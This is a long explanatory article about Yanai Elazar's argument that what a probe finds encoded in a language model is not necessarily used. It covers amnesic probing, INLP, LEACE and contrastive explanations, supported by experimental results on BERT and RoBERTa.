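# Yanai Elazar on what probing can and cannot show about the inside of a language model

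## What a probe measures, and why encoded does not mean used

Yanai Elazar is an assistant professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where he studies how, when and why generative AI models work. He did his doctorate there and then held postdoctoral posts at AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI) and the University of Washington. As a doctoral student, he began criticizing how people interpret probing, a popular method for finding out what information a language model contains. He objects that researchers find a piece of information in a model and conclude that the model relies on it, which doesn't follow.

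### How a probe works

A language model computes a vector for each word in a text, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. The vector for a word at a given layer is the word's representation at that layer. Much of the early probing research studied BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict words that have been blanked out of a sentence from the words that remain. The base version has twelve layers, and after the twelfth it converts the representation of a missing word into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Nobody chose what the numbers in these representations should stand for, and a person can't tell by looking at them.

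A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from the vectors a language model computes for it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's sixth layer encodes tense. She runs a few thousand sentences through BERT, saves the layer-six vector for each main verb, and labels each one "past" or "present". She then trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector and tests it on new sentences. BERT's weights stay fixed. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts "past" if the sum passes a threshold. If it does much better than always guessing the more common label, she concludes that layer six encodes tense. Researchers have used probes to test for sentence length, word order, part of speech, the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, and many other properties.

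In *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) found researchers who took a high probe score to mean that the representation was of good quality, or that the information in it was readable or extractable, often without defining those words. Some went further and took a linear probe to reveal the features that the model itself uses. Elazar (2022) objects to that last step. In *Causal Attributions in Language Models*, a talk at ETH Zürich in February 2022, he said that probing answers the question "What is encoded in the representation?" while the interesting question is "What is being used for prediction?" Information is encoded, in this sense, if a probe can recover it, and used if removing or changing it would alter the model's output.

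### A model with two numbers

A toy model shows how information can be encoded but not used. It classifies film reviews as "positive" or "negative" and represents each review with two numbers. The first is +1 if the main verb is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present. The second is +1 if the reviewer liked the film and −1 if not. The model outputs "positive" whenever the second number is above zero, regardless of the first.

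A linear probe trained to predict tense from this representation will put all its weight on the first number and score 100 percent. But setting that number to −1 for every review, or shuffling it at random, changes none of the answers. Doing the same to the second number causes wrong answers. A probe for the reviewer's opinion would also score 100 percent, so only the intervention shows that the answers depend on the second number and not the first.

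The problem gets worse when features of the data are correlated. Suppose people tend to use the past tense for films they disliked. A researcher could find that the model encodes tense perfectly and that it gives more negative answers for past-tense reviews, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that tense matters to the model.

A researcher trains the model first and then trains the probe on a different task. In Belinkov's notation, the model *f* maps a text *x* to an output *y*, and the probe *g* maps the layer-*l* representation *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to a property *z*. The output *y* plays no part in training or scoring the probe. A probe can also use information the model ignores, because it learns its own weights, separate from those of the model's later layers. The probe's accuracy alone therefore supports no claim about the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues state this strongly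 in *Amnesic Probing* (2020; journal version 2021), writing that a good score gives "no evidence for or against" the model's use of the information.

The warning that encoded does not mean used is now standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists it among the known problems with probes, and adds that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) also separates what a probe can decode from what a model relies on, and cites Elazar's work for a test of reliance.

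### Do real networks behave like the toy?

The argument so far shows that a model *could* encode information it doesn't use. Whether trained networks do so is an empirical question. One could reasonably expect that they don't, because training pushes a network toward whatever helps with its task, and information that survives to a late layer would then be there because the network uses it. Elazar and his colleagues cite several papers that bear on this question, some more directly than others.

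Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of extracting the answer from the representation. They tested this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, using part-of-speech tagging, where each word gets one of 45 tags. They also built a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a randomly drawn tag, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity and argued that researchers should prefer probes with high selectivity.

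This is a serious problem for careless probing, but it is different from the one Elazar raises. Selectivity helps separate what the representation contributes from what the probe contributes, but it doesn't measure the model's behaviour. The tense probe in the film-review model memorises nothing, yet its score would still mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the model uses tense.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. From a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept only the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in that data, so it can't help a network tell the answers apart. They trained a second network on an ordinary sample of the same size and probed both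 for tense. For one architecture, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe scored 82.8 percent on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent on the other. Guessing would score 50 percent. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Nobody knows whether the ordinary network used tense, but the restricted network still shows that encoded does not mean used, because tense was no help in its training task and a probe found it anyway. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random vectors instead, probe scores for tense fell to the low sixties, though they remained about equal for the two kinds of training data.

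They also ran a cleaner test on artificial strings of letters. The network's task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* after the first position in half of the strings, chosen at random. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. When they shrank the network's representation, the probe's accuracy dropped while accuracy on the task held steady, which suggests that a network with spare capacity retains information it doesn't use. This is fairly direct evidence for the second premise, and it weakens the idea that any information in the representation must serve a purpose.

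Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a new task. They kept BERT's first few layers, gave all the later ones random weights, and fine-tuned the whole model on sentiment, question answering and grammatical acceptability. Probes for these tasks did little better than chance on each of the first six layers, yet keeping those layers gave large gains after fine-tuning. Probe scores matched the layers' usefulness more closely when there were only 500 training examples.

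So a layer with a low probe score could still be a useful starting point for more training, during which every weight can change. Elazar's question is about a finished model making a prediction, and these results are at most suggestive about that.

Newer work has found the gap between encoded and used information in much larger models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials where a model had picked the wrong answer out of roughly fifty candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74 percent of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

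Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a representation into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on the number deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. On held-out data the difference shrank to 12 percent against 8.5 percent. Unlike the first number in the toy model, the probe-only features do affect the answer a little, but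 a good deal less than their place in the probe would suggest.

### How much information, and how easy to get

While this was going on, other researchers were arguing about what "encoded" ought to mean in the first place. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe estimates mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the representation *R* reduces one's uncertainty about the property *Z*:

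*I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)*

Here *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A probe can't compute *H(Z | R)* exactly, but its average prediction loss is never lower than *H(Z | R)*, so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, and Hewitt and Liang's preference for selective probes is a mistake.

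By the same reasoning, if BERT gives different sentences different representations, as it almost certainly does, those representations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. In principle, one could work backwards from them to the sentence. Anything that can be worked out from the text is therefore encoded, and one can know this without training a probe. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study how *easy* information is to extract, though they did not try to measure this ease themselves.

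Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did have a measure. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a probe and then only the corrections that he needs after applying it. In one version of their method the total cost is

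*L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(z<sub>i</sub> | r<sub>i</sub>)*

where the sum runs over all the labelled words. If the property is laid out plainly in the representation, a simple probe will do and the message is short. On the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, their probe scored 97.5 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9 percent on random ones, which doesn't sound very different. The messages took 85 and 470 kilobits. On the word vectors themselves the probe was actually more accurate on the random tags, and the message length still favoured the real ones.

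Elazar and colleagues describe their own discussion as "somewhat orthogonal" to these two accounts. Both accounts relate the representation to the property, and neither covers the model's output. The film-review model shows why this matters. It encodes tense in a single number, so a probe needs only one weight to read it and the message could hardly be shorter, but the model does not use that number to produce its output.

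"Somewhat" seems like the right word, though, because a model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract, and what is easy for a probe may also be easy for them. Belinkov reports a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the properties that were easier to extract, by Voita and Titov's measure, were also the ones that the model's predictions tended to follow. Ease of extraction is therefore a sensible guide to which properties to test for use, but it can't show whether the model uses any particular one.

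### What a failed probe rules out

Elazar doesn't want people to stop probing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) called the discovery of encoded properties "The first step of a long journey" in an earlier talk at Google Research on *Amnesic Probing*. Their method starts by training a probe, then removes a property from the representation and measures how the model's predictions change. They also write in the paper that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information.

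This is hard to reconcile with "no evidence for or against". If a probe's failure rules out use, then its success must be at least slight evidence of use, because it rules out one way the information could have gone unused. The strength of that evidence depends on how often probes fail. Probes succeed for nearly every property that people have tried on BERT, so one more success is very weak evidence, and the practical advice stands.

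More importantly, the claim is false for linear probes. In the model with two numbers, suppose each is independently +1 or −1 and the property is whether they match. No linear classifier can get more than three of the four combinations right. Logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe, ends up with weights of zero and does no better than chance. But a later layer with a few hidden units can compute whether the numbers match. The model's output could depend only on that property, yet a researcher who trusted the failed probe would rule it out.

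Something like this may happen in BERT. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, so that a linear probe could no longer find it there. In the version of the experiment where no words were hidden from BERT, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The later layers presumably rebuilt it from traces that a linear probe can't detect. But the removal skipped BERT's special marker tokens, so some of the information could have come through them. Elazar and colleagues warn that their method removes only linear information, but they don't connect this warning to the claim about failed probes.

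The claim would hold for the best possible probe of all the words' representations, but that probe would rule out almost nothing. If it failed, the information would be missing from the representations, and no later step could recover it. The probe would have to cover all the words because a model might fetch the information from another word's representation. But it would almost never fail, because Pimentel and colleagues' result implies that it would find everything that one could work out from the sentence.

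The claim is strongest at BERT's last layer, where, as Elazar pointed out in Zürich, the model only multiplies the representation by a matrix to get its word scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the same numbers that a linear probe weighs, so if no weighted sum tracks the property, no single word's score does either. At any earlier layer, the model may still use information that a linear probe fails to find.

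## Testing use by removing information: amnesic probing

A direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to take the property away and see whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues built a method on this idea and called it amnesic probing. Engineers do something similar in an ablation, where they remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it works. With a language model, though, it isn't obvious what to remove. No single number in BERT stands for part of speech, and nobody can delete part of speech from the text, because there is no sentence in which "ran" is the same word but not a verb. So they edit the representation instead. Elazar laid out the steps in his Zürich talk:

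1. Run text through the model and save each word's representation at some layer.
2. Train a probe to predict the property from those representations. If it fails, there is nothing to test.
3. Edit the representations so that a linear probe can no longer predict the property.
4. Check that the edit removed the property and little else.
5. Pass the original and the edited representations through the rest of the model and compare the outputs.

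Whether the outputs differ shows whether the model was using the property. Most of the later criticism concerns steps 3 and 4.

### Removing a property with INLP

Adversarial training was a common way to remove information at the time, and Elazar had already found a problem with it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race from the network's representation. (The race labels were themselves automatic guesses, based on wording and location.) The network was also trained to make the adversary fail. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary scored 49.0 percent, about the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the information seemed to be gone. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the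 same tweets, scored 56.0 percent, compared with 64.5 percent when the network was trained without an adversary. The training had removed some of the information, but some remained that the adversary could not detect. Elazar also pointed out in Zürich that adversarial training changes the model's weights, which makes it unclear whether one is still studying the same model.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method that leaves the weights alone, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts with an ordinary linear probe, whose weights form a matrix *W*. It then finds a projection matrix *P* such that

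*W(Px) = 0*

for every representation *x*. If the probe has a single weight vector *w*, the projection is

*Px = x − (w·x / w·w) w*

which subtracts the part of *x* that lies along *w* and keeps everything else. The probe now gives the same output for every word. A new probe can usually find the property again along some other direction, so INLP trains one, projects out its directions too, and repeats. In the BERT experiments it stopped when a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

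INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can find. In one of Ravfogel and colleagues' tests, a linear classifier at first perfectly separated words with male associations from words with female ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85.0 percent.

### Two controls

BERT's representations have 768 numbers, and each round of INLP removes as many directions as the property has labels. There are 41 dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role (subject, object and so on), and INLP needed 18 rounds for them. That makes 738 directions, although some overlap. Removing that much of a representation will damage the output whatever the directions represent.

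Elazar and colleagues compare each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If random removal does as much damage as targeted removal, the result is not evidence that the model uses the property.

Their other control checks whether INLP removed too much. They attach each word's true label, as a short vector, to the word's edited representation and retrain the model's final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. This test is fairly lenient because, as they acknowledge, retraining could also make up for the loss of something unrelated.

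### BERT without parts of speech

Elazar and his colleagues first tested the last layer of BERT on unmasked text. The input then includes the word the model has to predict, and the model gets about 94 percent right. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words predicted after random removal | Words predicted after targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
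| Dependency labels | 11.44 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.22 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.76 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 86.09 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase starts | 59.25 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Phrase ends | 58.51 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The coarse part-of-speech tags give the clearest positive result. Removing them cut accuracy from 94.12 to 61.92 percent, while random removal lowered it by less than five points. When Elazar and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy rose to 97.26 percent. It can exceed the original figure because of the retraining. Adding labels to an unedited representation also raised accuracy by three or four points. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.78 percent, so INLP must have removed other information as well.

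The errors fit this reading. With the words masked, BERT's accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 percent after the removal, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. It began to put content words where grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number it replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. If the removal had only made the model noisier, its errors would probably have been more even across word types.

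The important negative result is that removing information about phrase ends hardly affected BERT's word predictions. A probe finds phrase ends with 83.09 percent accuracy, far above the 58.51 percent for guessing, but prediction accuracy after removal was 94.32 percent, slightly up from 94.00. The distribution of scores across all words also barely changed, so the result doesn't come from looking only at the top word. The effect was slightly larger with masked words, where accuracy fell from 57.71 to 56.19 percent, compared with 57.27 after random removal. That drop is still far smaller than the 24 points BERT lost without coarse part-of-speech tags.

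Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (a rank correlation of 0.085, *p* = 0.871). This evidence is too weak to establish that probe scores and use are unrelated. With six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and two of the six are versions of part of speech. INLP also removed very different numbers of directions for different properties, which is why Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a model doesn't necessarily use a property it encodes, and phrase ends look like one.

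### The last layer and the layers before it

That counterexample leaves open whether BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, because it tests deletion only after the last layer, when all that remains is to turn the representation into word scores. BERT might, for example, use the end of a phrase at layer 6 to determine which noun a verb belongs to. By layer 12, the word scores might depend only on that answer, so deleting the phrase boundary wouldn't change them, even though it was still in the representation.

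Elazar and colleagues suspected this and repeated the removal at every layer. With masked words, removing information about phrase ends had the most effect at layer 6. Removing information about phrase starts had a small effect, which was largest at layers 5 and 7.

The same experiment is also relevant to the pipeline hypothesis. Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued in 2019 that BERT handles language in the order of a traditional processing pipeline, with part of speech in the early layers and properties such as named entities later. They based this on where the information was easiest to extract. In unmasked text, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with random removal. Removing named-entity information also did the most damage at layer 11, which does agree with the hypothesis. With masked words, part of speech mattered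 most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, and named entities mattered most at layer 4.

It's hard to know how much this counts against the pipeline, partly because Tenney and colleagues studied a larger version of BERT. More importantly, a small drop after an early removal could mean either that the property didn't matter there or that later layers rebuilt it. In unmasked text, later layers mostly rebuilt part of speech after its removal from the first seven layers, but in masked text its removal from layer 2 was close to permanent. In both settings, removal did the most damage roughly where it was hardest to undo. Elazar and colleagues leave open whether recovery and use are related.

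Elazar and his coauthors also warn readers to be careful with causal interpretations of amnesic probing in general. A probe can rely on any feature that happens to correlate with the label, so what INLP removes only approximates the property.

### Damage to other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) objected in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that removing a property can also remove features correlated with it. They trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help them predict the answer. Removing the property with INLP still lowered their accuracy. On a language inference task where the property was the presence of negation words, accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and the answer were correlated in the data given to INLP.

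This can happen in the film-review model, which stores tense and opinion each as +1 or −1 and uses only the opinion number. Suppose half the reviews are in the past tense, and that 80 percent of those are negative while 80 percent of the present-tense ones are positive. INLP's first probe finds the tense number, and the projection sets it to zero. But a new probe can still predict tense with 80 percent accuracy from the opinion number, so INLP removes that too. The model now gives every review the same answer, and a researcher wrongly concludes that it relied on tense.

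In a large representation, random removal wouldn't expose the mistake, because removing a few random directions would hardly change the opinion number. Giving the labels back would expose it, since a retrained model could get only 80 percent right from tense alone. Kumar and colleagues leave out this control and describe amnesic probing as if a drop in accuracy were enough. Their results are still a good reason to want a more precise way of removing information.

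Two later methods use class averages instead of a series of probes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection, which takes the difference between the average representation of one class and the average of the rest, and projects out that direction. The method needs one direction per class and does not have to be repeated.

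Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why averages are the right target. A linear probe's average score for a class depends only on the average representation of that class. If every class has the same average, no linear probe trained with the usual kinds of loss can beat one that ignores the representation, and the converse holds too. LEACE makes the smallest edit, in the least-squares sense, that equalises the averages:

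*r(x) = x − S⁺QS(x − μ)*

Here *μ* is the average of all the representations, *S* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *Q* projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and *S⁺* undoes the rescaling.

In the film example, LEACE sets the tense number to zero and subtracts the average opinion number for reviews in the same tense from each review's opinion number. Past-tense reviews average −0.6, so a positive one moves from +1 to +1.6 and a negative one from −1 to −0.4. Present-tense reviews move to +0.4 and −1.6. Every sign stays the same, so the model's answers don't change, and the test gives the correct result that the model doesn't use tense. Mean projection also preserves the signs. Neither method works in every case, because if the opinion number could take small values such as 0.3, the subtraction would flip some answers.

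In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy on unmasked text after targeted removal, with random removal in brackets. Accuracy before any removal was 94.12.

| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
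|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so under Elazar's control those results are not evidence that the model uses them. All three properties had passed this control in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to random factors in INLP, which needed more rounds this time. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage than random removal for all three, and returning the labels brought accuracy to nearly 97 percent.

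The evidence still suggests that BERT uses these properties, but the measured effect is much smaller than first reported. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points in the 2021 experiments and by about 4 points with LEACE. Much of the original drop probably came from damage to other features.

The 2025 figures come from single runs. Fokkens and Sommerauer had also helped to invent mean projection, one of the methods tested, although LEACE, from a mostly different group, did about as well. The larger gap is that the study didn't retest named entities or phrase boundaries. The data was unavailable, and the researchers expected little from it because they said INLP had shown no clear effect on either. In fact, INLP had shown a clear effect for named entities, and the lack of one for phrase boundaries was the reason to retest them, since it was the original counterexample.

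Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to extend the test to a newer model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. Removing part of speech at every layer raised the model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal left it at 0.69. They also repeated the layer-by-layer test on unmasked BERT. LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, as in Elazar's experiment, while their own run of INLP did the most damage at layer 6. INLP had removed 360 dimensions there, and LEACE had removed 17.

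### When removal changes nothing

Accuracy can drop because removing the target information also removes other information the model uses. Finding no drop can also be misleading, and the case against probing rests on such a result.

Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, tested amnesic probing on a task where they knew which two properties determine the answer. Each example replaces one noun phrase in a sentence with another, and the task is to decide whether the new sentence follows from the original. "I own a poodle" implies "I own a dog", but "I don't own a poodle" does not imply "I don't own a dog". The answer depends on how the two nouns are related and on whether the context reverses the inference. In one version of the language model RoBERTa, removing information about either property, or both, changed accuracy by less than half a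 point.

They then removed the correct answer itself. The probe's accuracy fell from 78 to 41 percent, but the model's fell by only 1.6 points, from 79.8 percent. A model can't keep getting the answer right without information about the answer, so the test had plainly missed something. The same removal lowered another RoBERTa model's accuracy by 16.5 points. Two BERT models showed no change in accuracy, but INLP had hardly lowered the probe's accuracy on them, so those results mean little.

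Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too few directions when a property has only two or three labels, leaving redundant copies of the information behind. Random removal isn't a useful control in that case, because deleting a few random directions never has an effect. A simpler explanation may be that RoBERTa's standard classification head has a nonlinear layer, which could use information that INLP leaves in place.

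Phrase ends also have two labels, and INLP removed only 22 directions to hide them, so the counterexample is less secure than it first appears. It does have one advantage over the inference task, because BERT's last step is linear and can't use any nonlinear information that INLP left behind. It remains decent evidence, and a retest with LEACE would be more useful than further argument.

Rozanova and colleagues proposed the reverse test, a "mnestic" intervention that keeps *only* the directions INLP finds and deletes the rest. It tests whether those directions are enough, whereas amnesic probing tests whether the model can do without them. Accuracy rose sharply as they added directions for the correct answer or for the relation between the nouns. It rose not much faster with directions for the effect of context than with random ones. The comparison with random directions is essential but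 noisy, since as few as three random directions sometimes matched the full model.

A property can also be changed instead of deleted. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" after a singular or plural subject. They used separately trained probes to score, from 0 to 1, how completely each edit removed or changed the information about the subject's number. INLP scored 0.33 at the last layer. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but shifts the representation to the opposite value, scored 1.00 and reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6 percent to nearly zero. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion itself is the problem. A singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English sentence has a subject without number, so an erased representation may be unlike anything the model or the probes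 have encountered.

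## Contrastive explanations: why this output rather than that one

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property at all, but a classifier with many possible outputs may use it for some choices and not others. For example, gender might affect a model's choice between "nurse" and "physician" but not between "nurse" and "librarian". In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and four colleagues, including Elazar, developed a test that can distinguish these cases. The test intervenes on a property, often by amnesic probing, and measures the effect on one pair of outputs at a time.

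### Fact and foil

The idea comes from philosophy and social science. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the story to show that a why-question usually has an unstated alternative. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

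Jacovi and colleagues call the output to be explained the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". They argue that people explain by contrast because it lets them leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share. An employer explaining why she hired someone, rather than not hiring him, needn't mention that he applied for the job. If the foil is hiring another candidate with the same degree, she can leave out the degree too.

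The evidence that people explain this way is mixed. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why the person was, say, a nurse. In another version, they asked why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked about four words when given an alternative occupation and eight without one, but they agreed across the two versions about as well as they did within one. Eberle and colleagues concluded that people "do not necessarily explain in a contrastive manner".

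That may be premature, since annotators who are given no foil could still have one in mind. Besch and Gerstenberg found that people infer foils in a fairly regular way. Across 15 short stories, the foil that participants attributed to a questioner correlated at 0.82 with what other participants thought could have happened instead. But the participants picked from a list of foils, so this doesn't show that they would think of one unprompted. Either way, the dispute matters more for how to present an explanation than for whether a model uses a property in one choice and not another.

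### The projection and the measure

The method applies to any classifier that ends in a linear layer. That layer has a row of weights *w* for each class, and the score for a class is *w·h*, where *h* is the final representation of the text. The model therefore prefers the fact to the foil exactly when *u·h* is above zero, where

*u = w<sub>fact</sub> − w<sub>foil</sub>*

Anything in *h* at right angles to *u* adds the same amount to both scores, so it can't affect the choice between them. Jacovi and colleagues discard it by projecting *h* onto *u*:

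*C(h) = (u·h / u·u) u*

This is the opposite of an INLP step, because it keeps only the part of *h* that lies along the direction.

To find out whether a property matters for the choice, they intervene on it and compare the model's probabilities before (*p*) and after (*q*):

*δ = p<sub>fact</sub> / (p<sub>fact</sub> + p<sub>foil</sub>) − q<sub>fact</sub> / (q<sub>fact</sub> + q<sub>foil</sub>)*

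This is the fact's share of the combined fact-and-foil probability before the intervention, minus its share afterwards.

Suppose a model represents each biography with two numbers and chooses among three professions. The rows of weights are (2, 1) for dentist, (2, −1) for surgeon and (−1, 1) for accountant. For a biography with the representation (1, 1), the scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the model answers "dentist". The intervention sets the first number to zero, which changes the scores to 1, −1 and 1.

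| Foil | *u* | Dentist's share before | Dentist's share after | *δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | (3, 0) | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| Surgeon | (0, 2) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |

In an ordinary removal test, removing the first number would lower the probability of "dentist" from 0.844 to 0.468, which would show that the model uses that number. The contrastive measure also shows that the model uses it to distinguish dentists from accountants but not from surgeons.

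The projection isn't needed to calculate *δ*, because the fact's share depends only on *u·h*, which projecting onto *u* doesn't change. The contrast comes from ignoring all the other classes when computing the shares.

Jacovi and colleagues do use the projection by itself to see how much of a decision rests on a single contrast. For biographies that their model labelled "attorney", keeping only what separates attorneys from paralegals changed the probabilities of all the professions much more (a divergence of 2.195) than keeping only what separates attorneys from DJs (0.528). Presumably signs of legal work distinguish an attorney from a DJ and from most other people, but not from a paralegal.

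### Word overlap, negation and gender

Jacovi and colleagues first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. In MultiNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, they added a telltale word to the start of the second sentence in each pair, such as "Indeed" if that sentence followed from the first (entailment) and "Though" otherwise. They trained RoBERTa-large on this data, then masked one word at a time to see which mattered most for each fact and foil. In 96 to 98 percent of cases, the method picked the telltale word when it should have and another word when it shouldn't. This is good evidence for the method, although a single planted word is much easier to isolate than a property like gender.

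They then studied a RoBERTa-large model that was trained on the ordinary data and was 90.1 percent accurate. They tested three properties known to give away answers in such datasets. One is word overlap, which means that all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Another is "hypothesis only", which marks examples that a model can get right from the second sentence alone.

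| Property | Fact | *δ* against entailment | *δ* against contradiction | *δ* against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Entailment | – | 0.006 | 0.433 |
| Hypothesis only | Entailment | – | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Negation | Contradiction | 0.195 | – | 0.051 |

On these figures, the model uses overlap to choose entailment over neutral, but hardly at all to choose entailment over contradiction. Jacovi and colleagues point out that this fits the model's predictions on the overlap examples, which were 64.4 percent entailment, 29.2 percent contradiction and 6.3 percent neutral.

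The same fit is also a reason for doubt, because they removed overlap with INLP, which can also remove correlated features. Overlap examples are so rarely neutral that INLP could have erased some of what separates entailment from neutral. In that case, *δ* would be high against neutral even if the model ignored overlap. Earlier work suggests that such models do rely on overlap, but it is less certain which foil overlap counts against.

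Amnesic probing was inconclusive for negation. Jacovi and colleagues suspected that the model uses negation but that the information is no longer detectable in the last layer, the only one they edited. So two of them rewrote 180 sentences by hand, adding a negation while trying to keep the meaning. For example, "A man is moving on the water" became "A man is not sitting still on the water". The added negations moved the model towards contradiction, mostly away from entailment.

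Editing the text tests the whole model, because the change passes through every layer. It also avoids the risk that an erased representation is unlike anything the model has encountered. But editing is slow, and it can change more than intended. One edit turned "The street is crowded" into the weaker claim "The street is not empty". That flaw probably doesn't explain the result, since a weaker claim is harder to contradict.

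The other main experiment used online biographies labelled with one of 27 professions. The model, again RoBERTa-large, was 87.52 percent accurate. When Jacovi and colleagues removed gender with INLP, the effect was by far the largest for "paralegal" against "attorney" (0.804), followed by "professor" against "teacher" (0.225). In the data, 9 percent of paralegals are men, compared with 62 percent of attorneys. Biographies for the two jobs use similar words, so gender is one of the few clues that would help a model tell them apart.

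They also masked names and pronouns in the text. "Attorney" was again the foil that mattered most for "paralegal", but *δ* was only about 0.105. Masking leaves other clues to gender in place, and INLP may remove more than gender, so the true effect could be anywhere between the two figures. The two methods' agreement on the foil is more convincing than either figure.

### The last layer and the choice of foil

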